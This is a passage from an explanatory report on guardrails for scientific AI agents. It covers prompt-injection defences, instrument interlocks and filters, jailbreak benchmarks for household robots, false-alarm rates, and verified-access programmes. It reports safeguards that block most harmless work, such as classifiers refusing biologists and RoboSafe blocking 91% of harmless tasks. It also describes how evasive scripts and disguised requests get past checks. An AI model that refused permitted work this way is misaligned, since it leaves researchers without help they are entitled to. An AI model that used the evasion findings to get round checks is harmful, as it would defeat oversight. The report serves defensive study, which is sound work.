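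The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without each of six defences. The success rates without a defence differ because each defence was tested only against the attacks it could act on.

| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text as untrusted | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Repeat the user's original task | 25.9% | 20.4% |
| Detect injected instructions | 25.9% | 19.1% |
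| Filter the results that tools return | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| Screen proposed substances or the final output | 25.6% | 11.0% |
| Look up substances in a registry of known hazards | 25.6% | 9.2% |

The last two work best, probably because they examine what the agent is about to produce, whichever route the attack took. The benchmark also suited the registry because every target was an established hazard. A newly designed compound might not be listed. The study gives no false positive rates for any of the defences, so it is unknown how often they would block ordinary chemistry.

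A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent can do little. Yao and colleagues tried their attacks on existing agents. One that writes synthesis recipes produced complete hazardous procedures for 45% of harmful tasks and completed 71% of matching harmless ones. CACTUS, which Lee and colleagues also tested, produced none for the harmful tasks but completed only 4% of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests on the whole agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or coordinating software changes.

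### From literature search to instrument command

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless experiment that shows where checks on an agent can go. An AI agent at the University of Toronto helped look for the best way to make a dye compound. Chemists prepared 28 small wells, 24 of them with different types or amounts of oxidant. The agent chose the order in which to measure the samples, sent them to an instrument that separates and identifies their contents, and interpreted the results.

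**The source of the text.** If the agent searches a scholarly index or the open web, a guardrail can record where each passage came from, restrict the search to approved sources and treat retrieved text as evidence instead of instructions. These measures don't show that a paper is right, so a source check might let through a paper that recommends an unsuitable instrument setting. A later check would then have to stop that setting from being used.

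The agent proposed which conditions to test, and chemists reviewed the design. The agent then drafted limits for the campaign, covering its objective, measurement method, injection volume, number of injections and the wells it could use. A researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's ability to act.

**The tool call and its parameters.** The agent could not command the instrument directly. For each request, software on the laboratory server checked the emergency stop, the execution switch, the approved limits and the settings for the measurement method. The system then confirmed that the sample existed, and a program on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on an allowed list, that the instrument was free and that the queue had room.

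The agent flagged two wells whose samples had probably not reached the instrument properly. Without that check, a mechanical fault could have been mistaken for a chemical that doesn't work. Separate software processed the same measurements and produced a matching ranking, and three chemists reviewed the identification of the product.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the fixed checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Three repeated an identical call, three were for wells already in the queue, two would have clashed with another user of the instrument, two would have created a duplicate campaign, one came when the queue was full, and one requested an injection before the researcher had switched on execution. These are ordinary mistakes, so the result shows that the checks are useful in routine work but is only weak evidence of how they would handle deliberate attacks.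 Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a stream of malformed commands could jam laboratory robots, and a queue limit or a block on repeated calls might give some protection.

About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record outside the approval step. Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. Liu and colleagues also stress that the checks are operational, not chemical. If a researcher approved limits for a dangerous experiment, the software would still enforce them.

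Limits can also change how an agent works. When the researchers replayed the stored measurements with tight limits on the number of injections, the agent typically reached the best well around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one run with enough injections for all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st injection.

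### Fixed checks and what they leave out

Most guardrails in the earlier sections are learned, so they can detect dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but rewording an input can change their output. A fixed check instead compares a command with a number or a list. If a heater's limit is 80 °C, the check rejects a command for 95 °C no matter how the original request was worded.

Laboratories use several kinds of safeguards. *EAA* (2026) describes an agent for characterising materials, with range checks on settings such as motor positions. In *PUDA* (2026), the agent can choose named commands and fill in their parameters, but only code that people have reviewed can move the hardware. *Mozi* (2026) gives drug-discovery agents different permissions, so an agent that searches the literature cannot start resource-intensive simulations or overwrite experimental data.

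A hardware interlock blocks an action when a safety condition isn't met, for example when a door is open. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine whose interlocks apply equally to the agent and to a person using the control panel. The interlocks protect the machine but contain no model of the coating process, so the agent could run a safe sequence that produces a useless mirror. The developers have not tested the system against deliberate attempts to break it.

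A team at Duke University and the University of Maryland did attack its own system. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, let an agent write new control programs for an experiment that traps single charged atoms and manipulates them with lasers. Each program goes through four steps:

1. A code screen rejects recognisable forbidden operations.
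2. A simulator runs the program without touching the equipment and lists every hardware operation.
3. The filter compares each operation with fixed limits for that device.
4. If everything passes, the filter issues a single-use token that is valid only for that exact call.

Operations that could cause irreversible damage need a token from a person. The agent has no access to the oven that supplies atoms, and the filter rejects any program that operates the gas valve. No language model takes part in the automatic decision, so an attacker cannot change it by persuading a model.

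The team tested the filter with 1,932 scripts. The filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts, though its false positive rate on similar work could still be as high as about 0.5%. It also rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit. Some evasive scripts got through because the code screen can't recognise every way of writing a forbidden operation and the simulator doesn't reproduce all the hardware's behaviour. A separate tool could also run files without this review.

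The proposed remedy for the first weakness is to replace the list of forbidden operations with a list of allowed ones. This would block unfamiliar code by default, but it might also reject a legitimate script that uses an operation not on the list. Guard models that treat every unfamiliar question as suspect have the same problem, although here researchers could inspect the list and add to it.

Fixed checks also restrict useful science. The simulator follows only one possible measurement result, so it can't fully check a program whose next operation depends on what the instrument detects. The filter therefore rejects any such program it recognises. The limits, meanwhile, cover only dangers that someone foresaw. Several laser channels could each stay within their own limit while their combined power was too high, unless the operator had also set a limit on the total.

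People can catch some problems that the rules don't cover, but their attention is limited. If a researcher had spent 30 seconds approving each of the Toronto agent's 465 tool calls, the approvals would have taken almost four hours. Instead, the researcher approved the limits once, which let the agent work for more than eight hours without a message from the researcher. A sensible compromise is to require individual approval only for actions that are hard to undo. By default, the EAA agent also needs approval to run Python code or system commands, because these can do far more than a named instrument command.

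### Harm that builds up over several steps

A limit on individual commands doesn't account for their combined effect. In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that carries warnings forward as an agent develops an idea, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews them. The guardrail assigns each stage one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest so far, and it rises one more step when certain kinds of risk occur together. Before each tool call, a second check considers the proposed call together with all earlier ones.

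In one test, an agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for information about antibiotic resistance and then asked for a protein prediction. An older monitor approved each request separately. SciTrace blocked the protein prediction and suggested a harmless organism instead.

The researchers found 80 cases in which the older monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them. It did best in biology and medicine, at 83%, and worst in information science, at 64%, probably because its rules focus on the production of dangerous materials rather than the piecing together of private data.

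These results depend heavily on GPT-4o's judgement, which matched human judgement less closely in physics and materials science than in biology and chemistry. The tests concentrated on high-risk tasks, so they don't show how often SciTrace would interrupt ordinary research. SciTrace made each run take 37% to 44% longer. Because it is a learned check, an attacker might still disguise the whole sequence.

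Engineers who build robots have long treated safety as a property of a whole course of action. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (May 2026) propose doing the same for language models. They describe how a system changes from one step to the next as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ),

where s is the state of the system, a is the action and ξ stands for outside influences. Designers define a safe set of states, and the guardrail's job is to keep the system inside it at every future step.

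Suppose a water bath must stay below 80 °C and warms by another 6 °C after its heater switches off. At 76 °C the bath is still within its limit, but it will reach 82 °C even if the heater is switched off immediately. A guardrail that predicts this rise would switch the heater off before the bath reaches 74 °C. The proposal calls this kind of intervention runtime shielding, in which a separate mechanism changes or blocks an action before the system carries it out. If the main controller can no longer operate safely, a simpler and more cautious one takes over.

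Ramnauth and colleagues applied a version of these ideas to small talk, at-home autism therapy and calming conflicts in schools, but not to laboratories. They do not claim absolute guarantees, partly because social norms are hard to turn into precise rules. Temperature and pressure are much easier to define and measure, so the method may suit laboratory equipment better than conversation. A safe set for knowledge would be harder to define, because nobody can measure how close an agent's collected notes come to a usable plan for serious harm.

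### Six guardrails for household robots

Xunguang Wang, who led the 2025 comparison of chat guardrails, also led *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026), which tested six guardrails on the same agent in a simulated home. Embodied agents control a body, such as a robot's. The agent received 300 harmless instructions and 300 harmful ones, such as starting a fire. Three types of attack disguised the harmful instructions in fixed ways, and two used programs to search for wording that worked. The researchers ran every test with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planning model.

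The table gives the share of attacks that ended in simulated harm, averaged over the five types. For Llama Guard and EMBGuard, it shows the versions that read only the instruction. The false positives are for DeepSeek, and the processing times are averages for harmless tasks with GPT-4o.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek | Harmless tasks blocked | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
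| None | – | 47.7% | 41.9% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Instruction, by debate between models | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.7 s |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.0 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with a language model | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.8 s |

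No single guardrail was best at protection, usefulness and speed. RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but mostly by blocking almost everything. With GPT-4o, it intervened in 93% of attacks and 91% of harmless tasks. The agent completed only 11% of harmless tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% with no guardrail. Llama Guard was much better at telling attacks from harmless tasks, intervening in 60% of attacks but fewer than 3% of harmless tasks, although it let more harm through.

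AgentSpec's fixed rules were almost unaffected by how attacks were worded, but they missed between 79% and 83% of attacks with each type of disguise. The miss rate of Llama Guard, a learned check, ranged from 15% to 67% when it read the instruction. The range narrowed to between 41% and 48% when it read the agent's plan instead, presumably because different disguises led to similar plans. However, reading plans raised Llama Guard's false positive rate from 2.7% to 21.7%.

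Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the robot's camera image made both of them miss more attacks. When EMBGuard checked instructions, adding the image raised its average miss rate from 33% to 64%. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects makes a request look safer than it is. A tidy laboratory bench might have the same effect on a guard that monitors experiments.

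### How far the robot results apply to laboratories

The trade-off between protection, usefulness and cost probably applies to laboratories too, because it follows from how the checks work. The benchmark's percentages probably don't carry over, because it used no physical robot and its attackers changed the user's instruction, not a paper or a tool result. Laboratory hazards may also be harder to detect. A camera can pick up a candle near a curtain, which a household rule can cover, but two clear liquids that react very differently may look identical.

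A laboratory instrument usually accepts a small set of commands with known ranges, so fixed rules can cover much more of what it can do than AgentSpec's rules covered in a kitchen. Fixed rules cover less when an agent writes its own code or moves freely around a room.

Learned checks may have more trouble in a laboratory. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) found that models that interpret images performed an average of 32% worse on more open-ended questions about laboratory safety than on general multiple-choice questions. They tested the models themselves, not guardrails, but a guard built on such a model would probably also struggle to notice a hazard that nobody had listed as an option.

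*Safe-SDL* (2026) uses failures on earlier laboratory safety tests to argue that automated laboratories need safeguards outside the model. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes one such safeguard, a gate that would check each command before it ran and keep monitoring during long waits. If a step timed out or the measurements became unreliable, the gate would block further actions and start a planned shutdown. Systematic hardware and safety tests of the gate are not yet complete.

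## False alarms, fallback models and verified access for scientists

Even an accurate guardrail will mostly stop harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 20 of them harmful, and its guard catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The guard catches 19 harmful exchanges and raises about 500 false alarms. The chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is then

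P(harmful, given a flag) = 19 ÷ (19 + 500) ≈ 3.7%.

Even a guard that caught all 20 would raise the figure only to 3.8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the guard could raise only 19 false alarms, or about one for every 53,000 harmless exchanges.

A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it. Anthropic says in its usage policy that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. The company may still warn, slow down or suspend a user it suspects of a violation.

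### Why biologists get more than the average

Some users would receive more of those 500 false alarms than others. Suppose biologists send 1% of the million exchanges, or 10,000, and receive 400 of the false alarms because their ordinary vocabulary resembles the restricted material. Their false positive rate is 4%, while everyone else's is about 0.01%. If the errors are independent, a biologist who sends 50 requests in a week has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 0.5% for anyone else who sends the same number.

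The average rate at which safeguards trigger can be far from what a specialist experiences. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had also arranged for most requests related to biology and chemistry to go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The overall rate can still be low if few sessions involve those subjects.

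Outside testers found rates that varied greatly by subject. The newsletter The Batch collected their results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's figure for ordinary use.

| What the count covers | Share rerouted or refused |
|---|---|
| Customers' sessions on all subjects | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
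| Humanity's Last Exam, a test with many science questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a session can contain many requests while a benchmark task contains only one. But the difference between 5% and nearly 100% is far too large for that to explain.

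### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. The company said it widened the block because it had become concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models with Fable 5's level of ability outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, a skill that could also be misused. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task.

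Timing also mattered, because Anthropic estimated that refining the safeguards before release would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The broad block let most users have the model sooner, but it mainly disadvantaged biologists and chemists.

Anthropic did not present this design as finished. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) and hoped the company would adjust them over time.

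The fallback softened the effect of the block, because a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer from a weaker model. A developer can therefore tolerate more false positives than if the system refused outright. The fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous work or has adequate safeguards of its own. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

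### What the 85% reduction measures

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and flagged requests now went to Opus 5.

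A working biologist might have noticed little change. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks a day, 8,500 on everyday health and school questions and 1,500 on research questions. A new classifier that allowed all the everyday questions but none of the research questions would cut fallbacks by 85%.

The August announcement applied the 85% reduction to biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would give similar numbers if everyday questions made up most of the fallbacks, but the narrower one does not cover researchers.

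Neither description gives a rate for missed harmful content. If 20 of the 10,000 original fallbacks were harmful, the 1,500 that remained could include all 20 or only 10, and the reduction would be 85% either way. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but does not say in the announcement how often it failed to.

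That number would be useful because a harmful request disguised as routine biology could have fallen inside the old classifier's wide safety margin. Narrowing that margin might let more disguised requests through, even if the classifier still caught every undisguised one. The retraining might also have improved the classifier enough to prevent this. Anthropic could settle this by running both versions on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing the two miss rates.

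### The rules for later Fable models

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released by early September, kept the August approach to biology, so requests about life sciences research and development still went to Opus models. Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity rules further, allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways of exploiting them. Cybersecurity safeguards then intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

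Security work has a fairly clear line between finding a flaw and building an attack on it. Biology may have fewer such lines, which could be one reason Anthropic chose to give biologists access by checking who they are, instead of allowing another category of request for everyone.

The latest release, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. It directs biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

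The safeguards seem to have lowered Fable 5.2's score only slightly on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The small gap could mean that few tasks triggered the safeguards, or that the system still did reasonably well on those that did. It doesn't show how well Fable would perform in a virology laboratory, where most tasks might trigger the safeguards.

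### What refusals and fallbacks cost

Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second among the models tested. Under a different scoring rule, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

The safeguards were on for both scores. For the higher score, Vals AI sent each refused question to Opus 4.8 and counted its answer. For the lower one, it counted every refusal as wrong.

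If both scores came from the same set of answers, the safeguards refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. Opus 4.8 added 37.6 percentage points (93.18 − 55.56), so Fable refused at least that share. Fable answered 55.56% correctly itself, so it refused at most 44.4%. Opus 4.8 therefore answered at least about 85% of the refused questions correctly (37.6 ÷ 44.4).

On these exam questions, switching to a fallback model avoided the loss in performance that refusals caused. Whether a scientist gets a fallback or a refusal can depend on how they access the model. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, but programs using the company's developer interface got a refusal unless the developer had enabled the fallback. A laboratory that connected its own software to Fable 5 and overlooked this setting could have lost more than a third of its answers on such material.

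The problem again barely showed in the overall average. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the full Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The difference between the main model and the fallback is likely to be bigger on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Some of that difference may come from the tasks themselves, since the diverted ones were not a random sample.

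Even if a classifier's false positive rate stays the same, the harm from each false positive can also change as models improve at different rates. In Anthropic's September tests on Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference within the margin of error. A scientist whose request was diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would have lost nothing measurable on this kind of work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so a scientist diverted from it to Opus 5 could expect a much worse result.

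Safeguards can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it store their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. It said it would not train new models on the data. The ARC Prize Foundation still declined to run its verified reasoning tests on the model, because this would have exposed its private questions. A laboratory with unpublished results or patient records may have similar objections. Anthropic has since let some business customers use Fable without this storage, and is introducing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account.

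### When the answering model changes

Fallback can also make results harder to reproduce, because two models may have produced what looks like one model's output. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer. Evaluators who wanted to score Fable 5 alone had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that Opus 4.8 had handled.

The switching is not random, so it can bias a comparison as well as add noise. Suppose a team uses Fable to label 1,000 papers by the quality of their methods. Fable labels 900 papers on other subjects with 95% accuracy, but the safeguards send the 100 virology papers to a model that is 85% accurate. Overall accuracy is still 94%. But if the weaker model tends to miss flaws, the virology papers will seem better than the rest because a different model labeled them.

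The same request can also reach different models on different dates. A question about interpreting a blood test might have gone to a fallback model in July and to Fable in September, after Anthropic retrained the classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score taken with the safeguards on can go out of date, since the company can adjust them at any time. Anthropic also suspended all access to Fable 5 for a period after its launch, which would have interrupted any study that depended on it.

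IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide, advises researchers to record the exact model identifier, the time and any fallback for each request. Researchers can then see when a switch occurred, but its effect on the results remains. To remove that effect, the team labelling papers could run all 1,000 on the weaker model, which would lower accuracy but make the comparison fair. The team could also run a random sample of the other papers on both models and use the difference to estimate the bias.

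### Whether open models make strict filters pointless

A determined attacker can get around a strict filter by switching to a permissive open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. Honest scientists, who prefer a supported product or work under their institution's rules, keep using the filtered model and encounter its false alarms.

Anthropic replies that Fable 5 offers abilities unavailable elsewhere, so the disagreement is mostly about how much better the guarded model is than the best freely available one. If an open model is just as good, a strict filter achieves little, but honest scientists who are blocked can easily switch. As the gap between the models widens, the filter protects more and blocked scientists lose more.

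Outsiders have few ways to measure the gap. Independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. The company's reply therefore relies largely on its own assessments. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as unusually capable, but also in letting scientists use them, and the broad block turned away customers.

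As open models improve, the abilities a filter withholds may become common elsewhere, so part of the filter's benefit is delay. That delay can still be useful if laboratories, companies that make DNA to order and health agencies use it to strengthen their defences. Distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, can shorten the delay. Anthropic warns that someone could then release a model with the copied abilities but without adequate safeguards, so it also uses its classifiers to try to detect distillation.

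Diverting a risky request to a weaker fallback model adds little protection if that model nearly matches the stronger one in the relevant skill. Protection then depends mostly on the fallback model's own safeguards. The gap between models can be small. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, though this test measures ordinary drug-discovery work rather than help with weapons.

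### Verified access

A classifier has to infer a user's purpose from text, but verified access gives the developer other evidence, such as where the user works and how their institution controls dangerous research.

In 2025, Anthropic already exempted some users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand. It checked whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. Protecting information matters because someone who steals a verified account gets the looser safeguards without any vetting. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of leaked credentials.

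Anthropic's current scheme for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers from a range of organisations. By September 2026, the plan was for participants to use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards, such as those for cybersecurity, remained on. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that stage. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only. By November, Anthropic had expanded it, and life scientists could apply through a form. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

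OpenAI offers two main routes to verified access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the first, a tier that lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's main models for biological work. The second is GPT‑Rosalind, a model that OpenAI built for life sciences research and opened to selected customers in April 2026. Eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to use it since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

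| Route | What verified users get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Vetting; for Mythos, 30-day data storage by default |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Main models for legitimate biology work | Vetting, with details of the organisation and its proposed uses |
| OpenAI, GPT‑Rosalind | A specialised life sciences model | Legitimate research aimed at improving health, with strong security and governance |

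The conditions given for GPT‑Rosalind come from Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), which covered the April launch. OpenAI may have changed details since then.

These schemes suit established institutions best. OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits less restricted access to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. A university with a biosafety committee and a security department can document its controls much more easily than a start-up with three employees or a scientist between jobs. Someone in a country that a programme doesn't yet cover may have no way to get access, however harmless their work.

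Low prices don't solve this when access depends on trust. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 subscriptions to scientists around the world, with standard ones free for a year. But for the time being, biology and chemistry researchers could use them only with Opus-class models.

### How much verification should change the threshold

The case for looser safeguards can be put in terms of odds:

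odds that a flag is correct = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate).

In the opening example, the odds that a request is harmful are 20 to 999,980 before the flag. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,900, which gives about 26 false alarms for each correct flag. If vetting made harmful requests ten times rarer, the same guard and threshold would produce about 263 false alarms for each correct flag. Interrupting verified users that much more often for each harmful request stopped is a good reason to raise their threshold.

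This reasoning leaves out how much damage each missed request could do. A trained scientist with a laboratory could probably make better use of dangerous advice than a novice. If vetting made misuse ten times rarer but each case ten times as likely to succeed, the expected harm would not change. Nobody has published good estimates of either number for these programmes, so a developer that sets thresholds for verified users relies heavily on judgement.

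Vetting could also fail against the people Anthropic worries about most. The company cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state could place such work in an institute with real scientists and publications and good computer security. Checking those things would confirm that the institute was competent without revealing what its research was for.

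### Five cases involving scientists

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on this kind of difficulty. It described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to the physician Céline Gounder in *Anthropic report* (2026). Anthropic blocked the conversations.

That description concerns what the research could have led to, which is easier to judge than what the scientists intended. A company that can read only the conversation with its model may be unable to tell whether the work is for a weapon, a vaccine or a defence programme. Blocking the work might prevent a catastrophe or stop useful research, and the company may never learn which.

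The cases make it hard to treat scientific credentials as proof of safe use. They are a reason to check the project as well as the person, and to keep monitoring after granting access. An institution's biosafety committee might be able to explain a worrying series of requests, which a classifier can't do and an anonymous user can't do credibly. Monitoring also has to cover a long enough period, because a research project can last for years and a reviewer who has only the last 30 days of requests could miss how it developed.

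Five cases can't show how common such use is, because they are the ones Anthropic found and chose to publish, and the number it missed is unknown. They also don't show whether verified access would have helped. Vetting might have rejected these scientists, or it might have admitted them and given them a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

Gounder's main concern is that Anthropic acted voluntarily. She argues that the cases expose gaps in the rules for AI safety, in the screening of DNA orders and in federal oversight of risky research. Stricter classifiers at one company would not close any of these gaps. DNA screening has one advantage over any model's guardrail because it applies when a design becomes physical material, whether the customer used Mythos, an open model or no AI at all.

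## Testing whether a guardrail holds

Before relying on a guardrail, a laboratory needs to know how it performs on the laboratory's own work. A developer's main reported score rarely shows this, because test results depend heavily on who wrote the prompts, whether the attacker could adapt to the defence, and which part of the system stopped each request.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
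|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | How systems, or versions of one system, differ on identical requests | Anything outside the set, and signs that developers trained on it |
| Newly written prompts | Whether performance carries over to unseen requests | Attackers who respond to the defence |
| Adaptive attack | How much effort it takes to get through | False positives, and attacks the testers did not think of |
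| Monitoring after release | What real users do | Misuse that the monitor does not detect |

Testers can repeat the same test with a fixed set of prompts. But developers can tune models to a well-known set, and an easy set soon stops revealing weaknesses. *SoSBench* reports that models such as GPT-4.1 can reach a failure rate of zero on AdvBench, a widely used collection of openly harmful requests. GPT-4.1 failed on about half of SoSBench's own specialist prompts, though a different program graded those answers.

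Evaluators can check such scores by testing with new prompts, which led to sharp drops in Young's study. These prompts must be kept private to remain new. Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of 15 prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse, and published a digital fingerprint of each one. Researchers who later obtain the text can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered it.

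Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences that looked strong against fixed prompts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) presents a way to automate adaptive testing of AI agents. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacking model writes new attacks against the particular agent under test, and a program checks whether the agent released forbidden information, made a wrong decision or took a forbidden action in a simulation. The researchers also saved attacks and replayed them on the same agent and on others. Because a saved attack is a fixed prompt, replaying it after an update can show whether the developer has fixed a known weakness, but not whether the update introduced a new one.

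The result of an adaptive test also depends on how hard the attackers tried, so Anthropic's researchers divide the number of vulnerabilities found by the number of attempts. Effort can also be measured in time. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. That is a large improvement, but it compares only two models, both now old, and seven hours is not long for a determined group.

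Monitoring real use can reveal both harmful answers that a guardrail lets through and legitimate work that it blocks. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The cases in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* also came from real use.

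The exchanges a monitor flags don't show how many harmful ones it misses. To estimate that, someone has to review a random sample of the exchanges it allowed, which is slow when misses are rare. If one in 50,000 allowed exchanges were harmful, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have about a 2% chance of finding one.

### Finding which layer did the work

A refusal can come from a guard model or from the main model's own training, and published figures often combine the two. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. When their guard blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the main model never received the request. Counting those messages gives the guard's blocks, and any other refusal must be the model's:

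guard's share = guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals).

The researchers placed WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two small open models that accept both text and images. They tested each combination of model and disguise with 100 harmful requests. The three settings differed only in what the guard received.

| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
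|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The third setting can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. It can, however, occur by accident in a test. Zhang and colleagues found that one popular benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions side by side without marking which one to give a defence. They did not show that this had inflated anyone else's published results.

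The share of refusals that came from the guard doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented. To measure that, the researchers ran the same attacks with the guard switched off. Attacks then succeeded 39% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% to 48% when the guard received the disguised requests. The guard therefore lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and disguise. In the unrealistic setting, the reduction appeared to be 38 to 59 points.

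In one combination the guard blocked 28 of the 100 requests, but successful attacks fell only from 57 to 48. Most of the requests it blocked would apparently have failed anyway, because the model would have refused or given a harmless answer.

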